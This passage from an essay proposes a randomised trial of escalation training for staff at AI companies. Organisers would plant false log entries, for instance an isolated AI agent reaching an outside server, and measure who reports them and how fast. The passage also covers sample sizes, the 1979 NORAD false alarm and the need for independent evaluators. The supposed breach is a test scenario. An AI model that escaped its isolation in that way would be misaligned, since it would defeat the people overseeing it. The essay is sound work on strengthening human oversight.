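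Most exercises also produce no usable evidence. Hurley, in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, quotes the security researcher Brian Donohue, who compares aimless exercises to a game of Dungeons & Dragons "with no real measurable outcome". The software company CYGNVS advises organisers to decide beforehand how they will judge the results, for example by response time and by whether the problem reached the right people. Both measures would suit a test of bystander training, but they would show only what people do when they know they are in an exercise.

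### A trial with planted signals

A company could find out more by testing the training on its own researchers. Every team would get the same thresholds for escalating and the same person to call. A random half of the teams would also go through the practice sessions, so that any difference between the groups would come from the practice. Over the following six months, organisers would add false entries to logs and alerts. Some would look like a serious breach, such as an isolated agent reaching an outside server, and others would be odd but harmless. The organisers would record who escalated each entry, to whom and how fast.

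Because the organisers know which entries are which, they could calculate $t$ and $d$ for each group and see whether practice had made staff more willing to act, better at telling the cases apart, or both. They could also count the false alarms about real events. Random assignment should give the two groups similar numbers of harmless oddities, so a difference in false alarms would show how many more the training causes.

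To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 51 per cent, the trial would need about 340 planted serious signals in each group if all the responses were independent. It would need more in practice, because members of a team influence each other. If each team received six serious signals and a tenth of the variation lay between teams, the number of signals needed would be 1.5 times as large, which means about 84 teams in each group. Few AI companies could spare 168 teams, so several would have to take part. If practice raised the rate to 60 per cent, 48 teams in all would be enough.

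Planted signals can be mistaken for real ones. On 9 November 1979 the North American air-defence command mistakenly sent a recorded exercise scenario of a missile attack beyond its headquarters, and fighter aircraft took off in response. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, and none of the aircraft carried nuclear weapons. In a company trial, the person on duty would need a list of planted signals to check before contacting the police or another company, and no planted signal should be able to set off an automatic shutdown.

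Staff would also know that some signals were false, because the company ought to get their consent to the trial. They could then dismiss anything strange as probably part of the trial. The organisers could reduce this danger by planting few signals, requiring staff to treat every signal as real, and telling people that a signal was planted as soon as they escalate it. They should stop the trial if reports of real problems slow down. Both groups would have the same suspicions, so the comparison between them would still be fair even if both escalated less than they otherwise would.

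Outsiders should run the trial and publish the result whatever it is. In most trials of student programmes, the evaluators had ties to the programme, and an AI company would have an additional reason to prefer a flattering result. They should also record what happened after each report, because a team that escalates correctly but gets no reply hasn't prevented anything.
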